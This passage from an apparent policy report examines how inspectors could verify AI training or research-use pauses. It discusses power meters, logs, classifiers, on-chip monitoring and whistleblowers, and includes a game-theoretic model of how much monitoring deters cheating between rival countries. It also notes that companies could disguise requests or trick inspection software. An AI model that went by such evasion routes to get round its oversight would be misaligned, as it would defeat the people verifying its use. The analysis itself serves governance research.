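All the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. If the results hold up in real data centres, inspectors could detect a breach of a pretraining wait at a monitored site within about a day. The meter would be much less useful for checking Amodei's wait, under which a company may keep training models with the help of older ones. It would detect plenty of legal training and couldn't show which model had written the code.

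### Looking inside the company

A company could log its training runs and let inspectors repeat parts of them to see whether they get the same results. Inspectors could also compare the total computing in the logs with what the site's chips and power use imply. A much lower total in the logs would suggest that the company had left something out.

The best records for checking a wait before research use would be logs of what people asked the new model to do and what it did. Scher notes that many AI companies already use automated classifiers to detect prohibited requests. Adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to an outsider that the classifiers covered every copy of the model would be hard. Staff could also disguise their requests, and people could disagree about whether an honest request fell under the exemption for safety research.

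The law could make inspection easier by allowing the new model to run only on listed machines until the wait ended. Any copy running elsewhere would then be a breach, so inspectors wouldn't need to judge what it was doing. They would still have to judge the work on the listed machines.

Embedded evaluators could check compliance with a shared waiting period by reading project plans and asking a team why it needs the new model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that evaluators with inside access are already working with Anthropic. The American nuclear regulator has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear plant in the country since 1978. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators of AI companies can look and warn but can't stop anything. A government would have to act on what they reported.

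Chips that recorded their own activity could give inspectors the most complete information. But Baker and colleagues warn that each country would have to trust chips that an unfriendly supplier might have tampered with, and that owners might need to replace insecure ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, finds that checking many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. It adds that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research first.

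Whistleblower programmes are the method most ready to use now, because they need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But these programmes only work if enough people know about a breach. Once AI models can do most AI research, a secret project will still need chips but very few people, so whistleblowing will become less reliable as recursive self-improvement gets closer.

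### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Inspectors don't have to catch every breach. They only have to make cheating a bad bet. Gan has worked out what that takes in a game between a leading country and a follower that have agreed to pause all capability research for 36 months. At each review date, either country can keep the agreement or secretly advance. His example gives both countries the same payoffs:

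| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances, and the other keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other secretly advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan builds the payoffs from the value of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology, and the cost of development. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1. Control is worth another 4, which goes to the country that gets ahead or is split equally if neither does. When both pause, each country has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 plus half of 4), minus a cost of 0.2, so its expected payoff is 2.5.

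Monitoring changes the choice, because inspectors may discover the cheating while the other country still has time to respond. If they do, that country restarts its own research, since racing gives it 1.0 and continuing to wait gives it 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. At that point, a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 have an expected value of about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Gan assumes that inspectors discover cheating at random times but at a steady average rate. A 32% chance of discovery within 12 months then requires an average of 0.032 discoveries a month, or one about every 31 months.

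This is a low standard, and a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would require six times as much monitoring by the same formula.

Both countries also have to accept the cost of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each finding per month, so the most either country would pay for is about 0.056 findings a month. At the start, the agreement needs only 0.032, so both countries still do better than by racing after paying for monitoring.

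### Why the agreement weakens with time

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. The leader therefore has less time to respond, and inspectors have to work faster.

| Months since the pause began | Months the leader has to respond | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
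|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow, even if it still detects cheating as quickly as before. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, the follower will already have been ahead for more than a month.

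Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement the most. If the cost halves, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheating follower to catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart research after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk in a 36-month joint pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

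The dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan says the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and his figure for the cost of monitoring is only an illustration. The agreement would also last only eight months if the follower had about a fourteenth of the leader's compute, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for China. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones from his simulation, a race at first looks so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating. With those risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

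He also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although the leader in his 36-month simulation still finished first. But the response time shrinks regardless of the payoffs, because compute keeps growing while research is paused. In the model, a pause that also froze each country's compute would not weaken in this way.

### Catching a breach of a short wait

A 60-to-90-day wait would end long before a cheating follower could catch up, so Gan's game doesn't directly apply. The leader would lose part of its lead and could resume on schedule whether or not it had noticed the breach. Less is therefore at stake in any one wait, but inspectors would have much less time to discover a breach. At 0.032 findings a month, they would have a 6% to 9% chance of discovering one before the wait ended. Raising that chance to 32% would take four to six times as much monitoring.

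The accidents at OpenAI show how slowly even insiders can recognise a problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers who saw odd traffic in May 2026 understood it only after an audit in July. A 60-day wait could easily have ended in between. A company that broke a wait would also be trying to hide it from inspectors, while these engineers were not trying to hide anything.

Deterrence would therefore have to depend largely on penalties after the wait. Suppose a company gains 60 days by cheating and inspectors eventually discover one breach in three. The penalty has to be at least as bad for the company as 180 days of delay, or the company will still gain from cheating on average. If later audits found two breaches in three, 90 days would be enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this kind of checking to tax audits, which look for evasion in past accounts.

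Late audits need records that the company can't rewrite. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code. A company could do the same with its daily logs of the new model's use, so anyone inspecting them would notice any later change. Inspectors would still need another way to find out whether the logs were complete.

A court can fine an American company or order it to wait longer. If a country broke the agreement, the other side's main penalty would be to suspend its own wait or restrict trade. That could end the agreement, so a government might prefer to overlook a small breach. A late penalty also may not undo the advantage if the forbidden research has already produced a better model that is being used to build the next one.

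The alternative is to give evaluators continuous access to the new model's logs, which might let them stop a breach within days. This would be expensive, but they would need to watch only a few companies and one or two new models at each.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Continuous access also increases the risk that inspectors will learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom limit their weapons because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

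In AI, an inspector who reads research logs to check a wait learns which methods work. A follower needs that knowledge to catch up, so inspections could speed up the spread of knowledge that a leader wants to limit. Lists of data centres would also help a country planning sabotage. Gan leaves these risks out of his game and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In his example, an agreement is impossible from the first day if monitoring uses twice as many resources. A government that valued the secrets at risk as highly as those resources would therefore refuse to sign.

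The most promising methods let inspectors learn whether a country has broken the rule without learning much else. A power meter outside the building can reveal training without showing the model or the code. Software inside could read a company's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research. Scher notes that a company might trick the software, and that inspectors would need proof that the software had checked the right code every time. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive data on small computer clusters that both sides have examined and can guard together, but these clusters still need to be built.

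*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, so that the two countries wouldn't have to agree on processors they both trust. The records would be evidence of how a company had used its machines, but inspectors would still have to decide whether that use was allowed.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. If those checks weren't good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Switching them off to enforce a 90-day wait on research use would be drastic, since the same chips may also be serving customers.

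Each government could instead inspect its own companies and share only its conclusions. This would reveal few secrets to the other country, but the United States and China would have to trust each other's inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could provide some independent evidence, but probably not enough to show that a company had kept a single model out of research for 60 days.

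Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, including voluntary ones at companies, to find out which methods work. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be one of these pilots. One group of evaluators could try to tell from the logs alone whether the company had kept to the wait, and another group with full access could check their answer. If the first group couldn't tell at a cooperating company, inspectors would be unlikely to manage it in a rival country.
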